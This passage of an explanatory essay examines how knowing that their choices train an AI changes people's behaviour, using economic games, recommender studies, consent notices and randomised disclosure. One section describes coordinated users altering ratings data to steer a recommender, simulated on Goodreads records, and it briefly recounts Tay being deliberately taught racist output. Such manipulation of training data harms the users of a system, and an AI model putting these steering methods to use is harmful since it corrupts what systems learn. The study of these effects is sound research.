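The findings seem to conflict mostly because Klockmann and colleagues had no group that was unaware of the training. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who did not. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about it and varied its consequences, and they write in the paper on pivotality that they were not studying the effect of awareness. If knowing about the training had made every Frankfurt dictator 10 percentage points less selfish, all the groups would have shifted together and the comparisons between them would look the same.

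Both programmes tested whether it mattered if people were training the AI for themselves or for others. It seems to have made little difference in either game.

The Frankfurt dictators became noticeably fairer only when what they taught the AI might harm them, whereas the ultimatum players taught fairness even if they would never meet the AI. The difference in roles may explain this. A responder who is offered $2 is already being treated unfairly, so she doesn't have to imagine how the AI's future partners will feel. A dictator decides the split, and may not think about the recipient's position until he might end up in it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither experiment was designed to test it.

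The two groups also taught in different ways. Dictators in Frankfurt were told that the algorithm would predict what they themselves would choose, so they taught it by example. A dictator who wanted a generous algorithm had to give up money to the recipient each time she taught it. Responders in St. Louis taught an AI proposer by rejecting its low offers as a punishment. They did not know how it would learn, but most people would guess that an AI whose low offers keep failing will start to make higher ones. Punishing greed may come more easily than giving money away, especially when the punishment costs a few cents.

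Several smaller differences could matter too:

- **Reminders.** The St. Louis participants saw the webcam and its label in every round, while the Frankfurt dictators learned about the algorithm from detailed instructions before they started.
- **People.** The Prolific participants were about 38 years old on average. The Frankfurt participants were students with an average age of about 25, and economics was their most common subject. Studying economics was also the one personal characteristic that clearly predicted how selfishly dictators chose.
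- **Numbers.** The 2023 experiments had at least 100 people in each group, and the Frankfurt experiments had about 30 dictators in each. An effect of the size that Treiman and colleagues first found could easily go unnoticed in groups of 30.

The most informative next experiment would be to repeat the 30 dictator games with an extra group that knows nothing about the algorithm. If those dictators were more selfish than the baseline group, results from both programmes would indicate that awareness makes people fairer. If not, the awareness effect might depend on having someone to punish. Treiman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether their result would extend to the dictator game, and the Frankfurt experiments do not settle this.

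### High stakes and real allocation systems

None of these experiments involved a system that allocates anything outside the laboratory, and none involved large sums. In the 2023 experiments, turning down an unfair offer cost a participant at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and suggest that if the stakes were high enough, personal gain might outweigh the wish to train a fair AI. If so, the awareness effect would shrink as the sums grew.

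The effect could also be larger in real systems, where people often give up nothing by making a choice that matters to others. A volunteer who decides which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney gives up nothing, whatever she answers. But if she knows that her answer will train a system that allocates kidneys, she knows it could matter enormously to someone else. In the games with small stakes, players gave up little and what the AI learned from them mattered little, so those games are a poor guide to cases where people can teach an AI something important without giving anything up.

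Fairness is also much clearer in a $10 game than in a hospital. Nearly everyone agrees that $5 each is a fair split, so people who want to teach fairness all push the AI in the same direction. Treiman and colleagues note that people disagree about whether kidneys should go to patients who have waited longest, who are younger or who need them most urgently. If told that their choices train an AI, some people might favour the young more strongly, while others might favour those who have waited. The average could stay almost the same while individual answers changed a great deal, and an experiment that compared only averages would miss those changes.

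People may not want to teach an AI to be fair. Treiman said of her own results that "other people might have different agendas". In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages. Tay's users were self-selected and risked nothing, unlike paid participants in a study that an ethics board had approved.

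People's beliefs about the learning process may also matter. Treiman and colleagues expect that participants would become more punitive if they knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings than if they thought it was trying to match people's sense of fairness. Developers who explained their algorithm more fully, as regulators might like, could therefore change the awareness effect, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

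Participants in the games also had to answer every offer, whereas people outside a laboratory can stop supplying data. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied contributors to the photography site Unsplash whose works became training data for commercial AI. They point out that creators can restrict access to existing works, make different kinds of new work or stop creating. A shopper who dislikes a system learning from her generosity can likewise ignore the app's question or order her groceries elsewhere, in which case the company would have no choice to record.

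## Why behaviour changes, and how a learner misreads it

A developer who finds that a notice changed people's choices still has to work out why, because the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose a customer of the grocery app reads that her answer will train the system, and gives up a Friday slot she would otherwise have kept. She may want to teach the system to put households without cars first. She may hope it will class her as considerate and give her better slots next month. She may think the company wants to see generosity, or dislike looking selfish on the record. Her neighbour reads the same notice and closes the app without answering.

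The log contains the same tap whichever of the four motives moved her, and nothing at all from the neighbour. But each cause should change behaviour under different conditions, so a developer who varies the conditions has a chance of telling them apart:

| Cause | Signature in the data |
|---|---|
| Teaching the system | The change appears only in choices that train the system, including when the person will never deal with it |
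| Steering one's own later treatment | The change appears only when the system will later treat this person according to what she did |
| Pleasing the researcher | The change reverses when the researcher hints at the opposite expectation |
| Being watched | The change appears whenever people know that someone is recording them, with or without an AI |
| Withdrawing or withholding | Answers are missing, shorter or false, and the mix of people who answer changes |

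### Teaching and steering

The teaching motive is the wish to make an AI system learn a certain behaviour, so that a choice serves a purpose beyond its immediate payoff. The ultimatum players who rejected unfair offers more often on behalf of strangers behaved much as we would expect of people with this motive.

On social media, teaching is harder to separate from steering, because one "like" can change both a person's own feed and other people's. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews research in which TikTok users followed accounts and shared videos both to make their own feeds match their identities and to stop the platform from suppressing marginalised groups in other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) asked 100 users of recommendation platforms only about influencing what others see, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with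 content or avoided it for that purpose.

Deliberately teaching a recommender can work. Many recommenders use the behaviour of similar people to predict what someone wants. Suppose most readers on a book site like bestsellers and a few like niche novels. A recommender that has seen only some of the ratings keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest, so it may offer bestsellers to everybody. In the model that Fedorova and colleagues built, a group of bestseller readers can prevent this by rating a niche book higher than they otherwise would. The recommender learns the niche readers' tastes if the group exaggerates enough, but too much exaggeration makes it treat the bestseller readers as niche readers.

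The researchers then simulated such a campaign on records from the book site Goodreads. They added niche books to the histories of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular titles, and trained a language model on the altered data. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly and overall accuracy hardly changed, even though the altered records were wrong about what the campaigners enjoyed.

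### A music player and what listeners believed about it

The best experiment on steering is by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They start from two ways in which a listener might respond to a recommended song. Under the naive policy, she does whatever gives her the most utility at that moment:

naive response = the action that maximises U(song, action).

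Under the strategic policy, she chooses a plan for all T songs that she expects to hear:

strategic plan = the plan that maximises the expected value of U(song 1, action 1) + … + U(song T, action T).

A strategic listener considers how her actions will affect later songs, based on how she believes the algorithm works. A naive listener might press "like" on a guilty pleasure, while a strategic one might hold back because she expects a month of similar songs. If there is only one song (T = 1), both act the same way because there is no later song to influence. Platforms typically assume that users are naive and treat their actions as a direct record of taste.

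A naive listener should behave the same way whatever she believes about the algorithm and whether or not she expects recommendations later, so the researchers varied both. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the others that the study was about what music the general population likes. After a five-minute warm-up, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to "likes" and "dislikes" in the next five minutes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and some read nothing about how it learned. The player chose songs at random throughout, so no listener's actions changed what she heard.

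People who thought the algorithm used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought it used listening time, according to the paper's abstract. (The averages in the text, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, give a ratio of about 1.8.) Promising people personal recommendations added 3.6 "likes" and "dislikes" per person and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and people spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to supply more feedback.

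One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in the hope of hearing more punk. A learner that assumed people rate songs only by whether they like them would wrongly conclude that this participant liked the song. When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they did such things on their own accounts, about 47% gave answers that ChatGPT classified as clearly strategic, though its classifications varied a good deal between runs.

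A demand effect is a change in behaviour made to fit what participants think the researcher wants. It is an obvious worry in this experiment, since "the algorithm pays attention to likes" can sound like a request to press the button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it was the main cause:

- Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, which revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked. Participants could hardly guess how the promise of recommendations was supposed to change them, yet it changed every measure.
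- People changed behaviour that their instructions had not mentioned. Those who read about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often than people who read nothing.
- Younger listeners responded to the promise mainly by skipping songs, and older ones mainly by pressing buttons, although both read the same words.

The promise of recommendations is the most convincing of these. The age pattern is weaker evidence, because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant. But if listeners were steering, facts about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. Listeners with nothing to gain may have been following habits from Spotify, which would still be steering of a kind. Some may also have wanted to be helpful.

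Everyone in the experiment knew that the researchers were learning from their behaviour. The results therefore measure the effects of having more to gain from that learning, or of believing it works differently, but not how people would have listened without knowing about it.

### Pleasing the researcher and being watched

Newer evidence suggests that demand effects are less of a threat in online experiments. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some participants what the researchers expected to find and told others nothing. The three experiments, with 2,252 people in all, used a dictator game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. The hint changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but had no detectable effect on their behaviour.

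These participants came from Prolific, as did the ultimatum players who trained an AI, so a wish to please the researchers is probably not the main reason for the extra rejections. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that they expect more rejections and another that they expect fewer. If participants want to please, the two groups' rejection rates should move in opposite directions, which participants would have no reason to do if they were only teaching an AI.

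People may also behave differently because somebody is paying attention to them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric plant where workers in a study became more productive whatever the experimenters changed. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes a simpler experiment, in which researchers sent a random sample of electricity customers five postcards saying only that they were in a study of household electricity use. Their monthly use fell by 2.7%, but the saving disappeared after the postcards stopped.

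It is hard to say how far this applies to other settings. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, eight of them randomised trials, and argued that the field needed new concepts. A developer can check her own case by telling one group that she will keep their answers on file and another that she will also use their answers to train an AI. If both groups change equally, telling people about the training did not cause the change.

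In the ultimatum experiments, the players who did not know about the training still knew that researchers were recording their answers. Both groups knew they were being observed, so observation alone cannot explain much of the difference between them. The 2026 experiments by Treiman and colleagues also count against that explanation, because people who agreed to AI training without reading the details behaved like the unaware players. WashU reported that players' habit of rejecting unfair offers continued even after the training had ended. This is harder to classify, because those players no longer had an AI to teach but were still in an experiment.

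### People who supply less, or nothing

The clearest field evidence concerns people who withdrew. In 2020 the photography site Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with others who had behaved similarly before the release but whose work was not included. Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, reports in *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* that the affected photographers uploaded around 40% fewer new images than comparable users and were more likely to leave the site.

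Several details suggest that the photographers were reacting to AI. The drop grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion made the use of such data obvious. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with more images in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps images out of AI training. Their activity on Instagram did not change significantly, so a move to Instagram does not explain the drop. But nobody asked them for their reasons, and it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a professional is protecting her income or protesting.

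Esade reports that the release also made new images about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive over three years. Those changes are much smaller than the fall in uploads, but a change in the mix of data can harm value learning more than a smaller dataset does. Suppose half of the grocery app's customers give up their slot 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. If half of the more generous customers stop answering because they dislike the training, the average in the data falls to 33%. The learner would wrongly infer that people had become more selfish.

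Chatbot users can hold back in less visible ways. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a participant who had tried a privacy panel described thinking longer before sending prompts and "removing or faking" private data. A comment collected in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) mentions artists who put anti-AI filters on their pictures. Fake data are worse for a learner than missing data because the learner cannot detect a plausible false detail.

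Even an offer of control can put people off. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) were less willing to use a chatbot for emotional support if it let them opt out of training than if it let them delete their data. Many were confused about how training works. Many people also refuse to share their data when they lose nothing by refusing. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), small-business owners had full use of a chatbot whether or not they shared their data with the researchers, and 18 of the 48 users opted out. They were refusing to share data for research, though, and might have answered differently about AI training.

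Many other users probably change nothing, because they don't know about the training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 53.8% of those surveyed did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, while 35.8% did. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that knowledge of data practices did not reliably go with protective behaviour, although some interviewees chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections that its developer, Anthropic, advertised at the time. None of these studies compared the same people's conversations before and after a training notice, so they cannot show how much awareness changes chatbot users' behaviour.

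### How a learner mistakes teaching for a dislike of unfairness

Missing answers at least leave a gap that a developer can count. Teaching leaves a complete set of answers that look perfectly ordinary. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of x dollars out of 10, with x below 5. The other player would get 10 − x, so the gap between them is 10 − 2x. She accepts if

x − a(10 − 2x) ≥ t.

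Here a is her dislike of each dollar of unfairness, and t is what it is worth to her, in dollars, to teach the AI by rejecting. (This a is the earlier weight α with its sign reversed, so a = 0.5 describes the same feelings as α = −1/2.) Solving for x gives the smallest offer she will accept:

cut-off = (10a + t) ÷ (1 + 2a).

Suppose a is 0.5. Before she hears about the training, t is 0 and her cut-off is 5 ÷ 2, or $2.50. After reading the notice, she decides that teaching the AI a lesson is worth $1.50 to her. Her cut-off rises to 6.5 ÷ 2, or $3.25, even though she dislikes unfairness exactly as much as before.

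A learner that assumes t = 0 has to explain the higher cut-off with a alone. It solves 10a ÷ (1 + 2a) = 3.25 and gets a = 3.25 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.93, nearly twice the true value. This does no harm if the system only has to predict what she will do in the same game under the same notice, because the prediction is exactly right. The error matters when the system uses the number elsewhere. Suppose it can give her $7 and a stranger $10, or give them $5 each. With a = 0.5, the unequal split is worth 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 to her, so she prefers it. With a = 0.93, the system values that split at only about 4.2 and chooses $5 each, so both people get less money because of a preference she does not have.

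More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. A cut-off of $3.25 fits every combination on the line

t = 3.25 − 3.5a.

Her dislike of unfairness, a, might be 0.5 and the lesson worth $1.50 to her. Or a might be 0 and the lesson worth $3.25, or a might be 0.93 and the lesson worth nothing to her. In all three cases she would accept and reject exactly the same offers, so a thousand more answers would locate the cut-off more precisely without narrowing the range of explanations.

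Random slips don't help either. Under the choice rule with reliability k, the probability that she accepts depends only on

k × [(1 + 2a)x − 10a − t].

For someone with a = 0.5, t = 1.5 and k = 1, this is 2x − 6.5. For someone with a = 0.93, t = 0 and k = 0.7, it is the same apart from rounding. Both would accept $3 about 38% of the time, and their acceptance rates also match at every other offer below $5. The learner would infer that the first person hates unfairness and is a little careless.

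A developer might try to tell the two responders apart by changing the total to $20. If the lesson is still worth $1.50 to the responder who is teaching, her cut-off is (10 + 1.5) ÷ 2, or $5.75, while someone with an a of 0.93 and no wish to teach has a cut-off of $6.50. But if the lesson's value to her doubles with the total, to $3, her cut-off is also $6.50 and the two are indistinguishable again. A developer cannot tell from the choices alone which assumption about t is right.

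The value t may not come from teaching, either. A hope of better offers later, a wish to please the researcher or discomfort at being watched could each add to the value of rejecting, and the cut-off reflects only their sum. The notice may also have made her think harder about fairness and really raised a to 0.93, in which case the learner that ignored teaching got the right answer by luck. To find out, a developer needs more than the choices of people who saw the notice, such as a comparison group that received no notice or independent evidence of how people teach.

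## Consent notices that most people do not read

In the 2023 ultimatum experiments, people learned about the AI from the instructions and saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. App users usually see a consent screen instead, with an "Agree" button and a link to details that few open. In *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues tested what happens to training data when people can skip the details.

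Asking for consent could alter the data in three ways. People who agree might differ from people who refuse. Merely knowing that an AI is being trained might change what people do. Or they might change their behaviour only if they read how the AI will use their answers.

Participants again decided whether to accept splits of money, and only some heard about AI training. The first experiment varied whether people could opt in to the training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

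People who did not read the notice had just agreed to let an AI learn from their answers, so they presumably knew that it would. But they had not read what the AI was for, so they had little reason to teach it anything. Or they may have clicked "Agree" and forgotten about it.

The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long reading one as the other, and their behaviour changed by similar amounts. Treiman and colleagues conclude that notices alter training data only when people engage with them, however much detail the notices contain. But people who spent no longer on the longer text probably skimmed it or stopped early, so a detailed notice that people read to the end might still have a larger effect. Even so, developers who lengthen a notice probably won't affect the data much or inform people much better.

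### Whether reading caused the extra rejections

Participants in the first experiment chose whether to read the notice. Those who opened it may have been more careful than others, or cared more about fairness, and might have rejected more unfair offers even without reading it. So the gap between readers and non-readers does not by itself show that reading the notice changed anyone's behaviour.

People who knew nothing about the training were not offered a notice, so they include both people who would have read one and people who would have skipped it. Comparing them with the non-readers also helps to show whether reading the notice changed behaviour or readers already behaved differently. If, for example, a quarter of people would read a notice and always reject 60% of unfair offers, everyone else always rejects 40%, and reading has no effect, the unaware group would reject 0.25 × 60 + 0.75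 × 40 = 45%, 5 percentage points more than the non-readers. If instead everyone starts at 40% and reading raises the rate to 60%, the unaware group would reject 40%, the same as the non-readers. Treiman and colleagues found that the unaware group and the non-readers behaved similarly, which fits better with reading having changed behaviour.

The evidence is weak because an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a gap of 5 points, and the gap would be only 2 points if a tenth of people were natural readers. The argument also assumes that the people who heard about the training were chosen at random, and that agreeing to it did not itself change the non-readers. The 2024 experiments give firmer support because Treiman and colleagues, not the participants, decided who heard about the training. Reading probably changes what people do, but the gap between readers and non-readers may overstate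 the effect. Measuring it properly would require choosing at random who gets the information.

### Separating who agrees from what they do

Consent selection can bias the data even if nobody changes her behaviour. Suppose the grocery company asks 1,000 customers for consent before it trains its system on their answers about Friday slots:

| Customers | Number | Would give up a slot if unaware of the training | Give up a slot after the notice |
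|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 20% | Not in the data |
| Agree without reading | 600 | 40% | 40% |
| Read and agree | 200 | 40% | 60% |

If none of the 1,000 customers knew about the training, they would give up a slot 36% of the time on average. The 800 who agree would do so 40% of the time, so consent selection adds 4 percentage points. The awareness effect adds another 5, because reading the notice raises the average among those 800 to 45%, which is the only one of these rates the company sees.

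The two errors need different remedies. A notice that nobody read would remove the 5-point error but leave the 4-point error. The errors can also cancel out. If the customers who refused would have given up a slot 65% of the time, the average for all 1,000 would be 45%, and the data would match it by chance.

A further problem arises when the mix of readers and non-readers changes. Suppose a newspaper writes about the app, and 200 of the customers who used to skip the notice now read it and respond as the other readers did. The average in the data rises from 45% to 50%, and a learner that has no information about the article would infer that customers have become more generous.

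A warning can also change who shares data (consent selection) without changing how they behave. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 610 people could share personal data with an AI and later bargained with algorithms. People were less willing to share when the risk of a data leak was ambiguous, but there was no sign that the threat of a leak changed how they bargained. The warning was about leaks, though, so it gave them no reason to change their behaviour to teach the algorithm.

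### What medical records show about consent selection

The best measurements of consent selection come from medicine, because a patient's record usually exists before anyone asks to use it. Signing a form does not change a past diagnosis, so any difference between the records of people who consent and those of people who don't must come from who consented.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of the reuse of health records. Only one compared the two procedures directly. Researchers in Australia wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and chance decided which letter each mother received. Under opt-in, where the researchers needed a yes, 21% consented. Under opt-out, where they needed only the absence of a no, the figure was 95.6%.

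Since the two groups were comparable, the results suggest that about 21% of the mothers would take the trouble to agree and about 4% to refuse. The other three-quarters would do neither, so their inclusion depended on the default. Most of the mothers missing from the opt-in group had not objected.

The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and better off than those who did not. Under opt-out, the mothers who stayed in did not differ significantly in age, education or income from those who left.

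Geneva's university hospitals got a similar response when they mailed a general consent form to 44,819 former patients. According to Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% never answered. Of the people who signed, 64% were Swiss, compared with 48% of those who never answered. The signers were also older and more likely to have cancer or chronic heart failure, but less likely to have dementia. Although the study was about how consent affects who is included in research, the hospitals' data-protection policy prevented the researchers from analysing the people who refused.

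Opt-in consent can bias a sample towards sicker or healthier people. In Geneva the people who opted in were sicker than those who did not reply. *Ethical issues in implementation research* (2008) describes a randomised trial among people with angina in which 38% attended a clinic under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, and the opt-out group was in poorer health. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by using an adjustment from another study.

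Data can be biased even when most people consent. In a New Zealand breast cancer register that de Man and colleagues reviewed, about 90% of patients with invasive cancer consented. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the patients without consent, compared with 3% of those who consented. On those figures, leaving out the patients without consent removes about a third of those whose cancer had spread. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) reanalysed their own study of breast cancer care in Scotland, keeping only the women who had later consented. The remaining data included nobody whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when she first saw a doctor.

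Researchers disagree about how well statistical methods can correct for such gaps. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* (2024) reports that Rothstein and Shoben consider the problem overestimated and correctable, and that others dispute this. The usual correction gives more weight to the people in the data who resemble those missing from it. This works if, for example, young customers who refuse are about as generous as young customers who agree. *NHS national data opt-outs* (2024), a study of people who withdrew their English health records from research, explains that such assumptions are hard to check because the data needed to justify them are missing for the people who opted out.

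A developer can at least calculate how wrong the average could be. If a share m of people are missing and a share r of the rest give up their slots, the true rate lies between

(1 − m) × r and (1 − m) × r + m.

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing people would give up a slot, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would. With r at 40% and the 4.4% refusal rate from the Australian opt-out group, the true rate lies between about 38% and 43%. With the 78.7% missing from the opt-in group, it could be anywhere from 9% to 87%. These limits account only for consent selection and do not include any awareness effect.

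None of these medical studies measured generosity. Replying to a researcher's letter is a small favour, so people who opt in may well be more willing than average to give up a delivery slot, but that is a guess. There is better evidence that refusals are also selective in AI training. In *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (2026), Zhu studied 9,611 news and media publishers and found that higher-quality outlets were much more likely to restrict the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

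### Opt-in, opt-out, layered and just-in-time notices

The choice between opt-in and opt-out determines what happens to people who do nothing. Layered and just-in-time notices differ in where and when people see the information, and a company can combine either of them with either default:

| Design | Who remains in the data | Who is likely to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: the company uses answers only from customers who say yes | Few, if people can ignore the request; often most, if they have to answer it | People who read before agreeing |
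| Opt-out: the company uses all answers except those of customers who object | Nearly everyone | Fewer people, because staying in takes no attention |
| Layered: the essentials come first, with details behind a link | Depends on the default | Many people may grasp a plain first screen, but few will open the rest |
| Just-in-time: a sentence appears beside the button at each choice | Depends on the default, but some people may leave the question unanswered | Probably most people, while they are choosing |

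The way a company asks can matter as much as the default. Among the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, the average consent rate was 56.5% when researchers asked by post, 85.5% when they asked aloud and 90.3% when the question was part of registration or intake. The studies differed in other ways too, but an app that requires an answer before it continues is more like asking at registration than asking by post. That may be why most people opted in when Treiman and colleagues asked them.

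Chatbot companies often use opt-out consent. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that six leading American developers used people's conversations to improve their models, and that only some let customers opt out. When customers are included by default, staying in is weak evidence of what they want. *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* (2025) found a consent rate of 95.0% under opt-out, at least twice the rate under opt-in. Yet 29.1% of respondents continued their visits despite having worries, and another 17.4% considered changing hospitals, depending on the answers to their questions.

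Collecting more data does not always make the sample more representative. *Choice architecture, privacy valuations, and selection bias in consumer data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2025) studied how the framing of a request affects the price people put on their Facebook data. An opt-out default lowered that price by 22% compared with opt-in. But some groups respond more strongly to framing and already ask less for their data, so a request designed to collect as much data as possible can over-represent them. In the paper's illustration, most people who share their data under such a request have low incomes.

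The wording of the first screen matters a lot in a layered notice. The non-readers in *Opting In?* were in much the same position as people who see only that screen, and the bare fact of AI training hardly affected them. If the grocery app's first screen says "Your answer will teach our system who should get Friday slots", even people who never open the link will know roughly what the readers knew, and they might also behave more like the readers.

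The second layer of a notice seems to have less effect. In *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used*, Kyi, Mhaidli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 people about the purposes listed in website privacy notices. Most of the descriptions left out what the interviewees wanted to know, such as how long the company would keep their data and how to have the data deleted. Kyi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which few people read the definitions of these purposes, and people given the definitions understood the purposes no better than people without them.

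The webcam label in the 2023 ultimatum experiments comes closest to a test of a just-in-time notice, and participants clearly behaved differently when they knew they were training an AI. But such a notice would make the data easier to interpret. If nearly everyone knows about the training when they choose, the data no longer mix informed and uninformed people in shifting proportions. The company can then be fairly sure it is recording aware behaviour, even if it would have preferred unaware behaviour.

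### When the least informative notice gives the cleanest data

A developer who wants data from customers unaware that their behaviour trains AI has an uncomfortable incentive to write a notice they will accept without taking in. With an opt-out default and a bland first screen, nearly everyone stays in the data and hardly anyone has a reason to answer differently. She could also record who opens the details and train only on customers who don't. Those customers would all have received a notice, but they would behave much as they would have without one.

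Researchers can be tempted to keep people from thinking about opting out. *The European Health Data Space* (2026) reports interviews about the EU's new scheme for sharing health records, which lets people opt out of research. Many interviewees welcomed this as a right. One of them worried that researchers would lose representative samples and said, "You want people not even to think about opting out."

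A consent notice that nobody reads has arguably failed, because the point of telling customers about the training is to let them decide whether to help build the system. A customer who taps "Agree" to get to her groceries, but would have refused if she had understood, has no more control than one who was never told. The only difference is that the company has a record of her consent. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* describes the same problem in medicine, where people often equate informed consent with a signature, and long, complicated forms can protect organisations from liability without informing patients.

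There are good reasons to publish a notice even if most people will not read it. Kyi and colleagues point out that a small group of people will always want to be informed. A journalist or consumer organisation can also read the notice on everyone's behalf, and a company that has described its plans in public is easier to hold to them. These are reasons to trust the company a little more, but a customer who does not read the notice has still not made a decision. A developer who selects customers for their inattention, or writes a dull notice so that people will not read it, is relying on customers not knowing what the notice was supposed to tell them.

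People who have thought about how data will be used may be content with an opt-out default, which keeps most of the records. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* (2025) describes a British citizens' jury that spent two days considering how a study should get consent to use patients' anonymised records. Jurors could approve of more than one option. At the start, 67% supported a fully informed opt-in and 83% a simplified one. By the end, support for these had fallen to 46% and 42%, while 79% supported opt-out.

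However, the jurors were considering medical records, and a patient who learns about a study cannot change the result of last year's scan, whereas a shopper can change her answer. If the grocery company explained its system clearly and made it easy to opt out, it might keep nearly all its customers in the data but find that many of them answered differently the next time it asked for their Friday slot.

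## Randomising disclosure to measure and correct the awareness effect

A company can measure how much a notice about AI training changes its data by randomising who receives the notice. This is called randomised disclosure, and under further assumptions it can also help correct for the change. Suppose the developers of the money-splitting system release an app in which one user proposes how to split $10 and another accepts or rejects the offer. They want the system to predict which offers people who don't know about any AI training would accept. During a trial, they show the notice to a random half of the responders and don't mention training to the rest.

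### Each person's two possible answers

Statisticians define such effects with potential outcomes, meaning what a person would do under each condition, including the one she never experiences. Let Y(1) be 1 if a responder would accept her offer after receiving the notice and 0 if she would reject it. Let Y(0) describe in the same way what she would do without the notice. The effect of the notice on her is

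Y(1) − Y(0).

This is −1 if the notice turns her acceptance into a rejection, 1 if it turns her rejection into an acceptance, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe it, because she answers either with the notice or without it. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the untold group shows roughly what the told group would have done without the notice. The told group's acceptance rate minus the untold group's therefore estimates the average effect.

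The numbers for this app are invented. Each responder gets one unfair offer of $1, $2 or $3. Acceptance is 60% in the group that isn't told its behaviour trains AI and 54% in the group that is, so disclosure lowers acceptance by 6 percentage points.

Only 30% of the told group read the notice. The others click past it, so their behaviour is still unaware. If the notice works only through reading, it has no effect on that 70%, and the readers must account for the whole difference:

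−6 = 0.30 × effect on readers + 0.70 × 0

effect on readers = −6 ÷ 0.30 = −20 points.

Comparing readers with non-readers would give a different answer. If 33% of readers accept and 63% of non-readers do, the gap is 30 points. The non-readers would also have accepted 63% of the time without the notice. If the average acceptance rate among people who aren't told is 60%, those who would have read the notice must accept 53% of the time when they aren't told. So 10 of the 30 points come from existing differences between readers and non-readers, and reading the notice causes the other 20.

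The −6 estimate applies to data that the company collects under the same notice, as long as the same share of people read it. The −20 estimate helps to predict the effect if that share changes. If 60% of people read the notice, for example, the company should expect an effect of about −12.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

The assignment has to be random and stay fixed. In the 2023 ultimatum experiments, some people refreshed the web page and were switched to a different group. Treiman and colleagues therefore excluded four of 217 participants from the first experiment and three of 339 from the second. An app has the same problem with people who own two phones or share an account, so the company should randomise by account or household instead of by visit.

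The untold group also has to stay uninformed. If 5% of its members hear about the training from a friend and react as readers do, the groups differ in awareness by 25 points instead of 30. The effect on people who know is then −6 ÷ 0.25, or −24 points, and the original calculation understates it.

The finding about non-readers in Treiman and colleagues' *Opting In?* supports the assumption that the notice works only through reading. But a first screen that names the purpose might influence people who never open the rest. If it lowers acceptance by 2 points among the 70% who don't read further, they contribute −1.4 points to the total effect of −6, and the effect on readers is −4.6 ÷ 0.30, or about −15 points. The −6 doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is the effect of giving people the notice, however the notice works.

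A notice may also drive people away. If 10% of the told group left the app, and all of them would have rejected their offers, the people who stayed would accept 54% ÷ 0.90 = 60% of the time. The company would see no effect. Before it compares the answers, it should therefore count how many people left each group.

The method of assignment can influence behaviour. Marginal Revolution's *A new critique of RCTs* (2025) quotes the abstract of a field experiment on soil testing in India. A public lottery chose the treatment group in some villages, and a private computerised process chose it in others. The researcher reports that outcomes can depend on what people know about the study, their own status in it and the way they were assigned. If the app's notice said "We are telling only half of our users", the company would partly be measuring reactions to that sentence.

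### How many people the trial needs

With one decision per person, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

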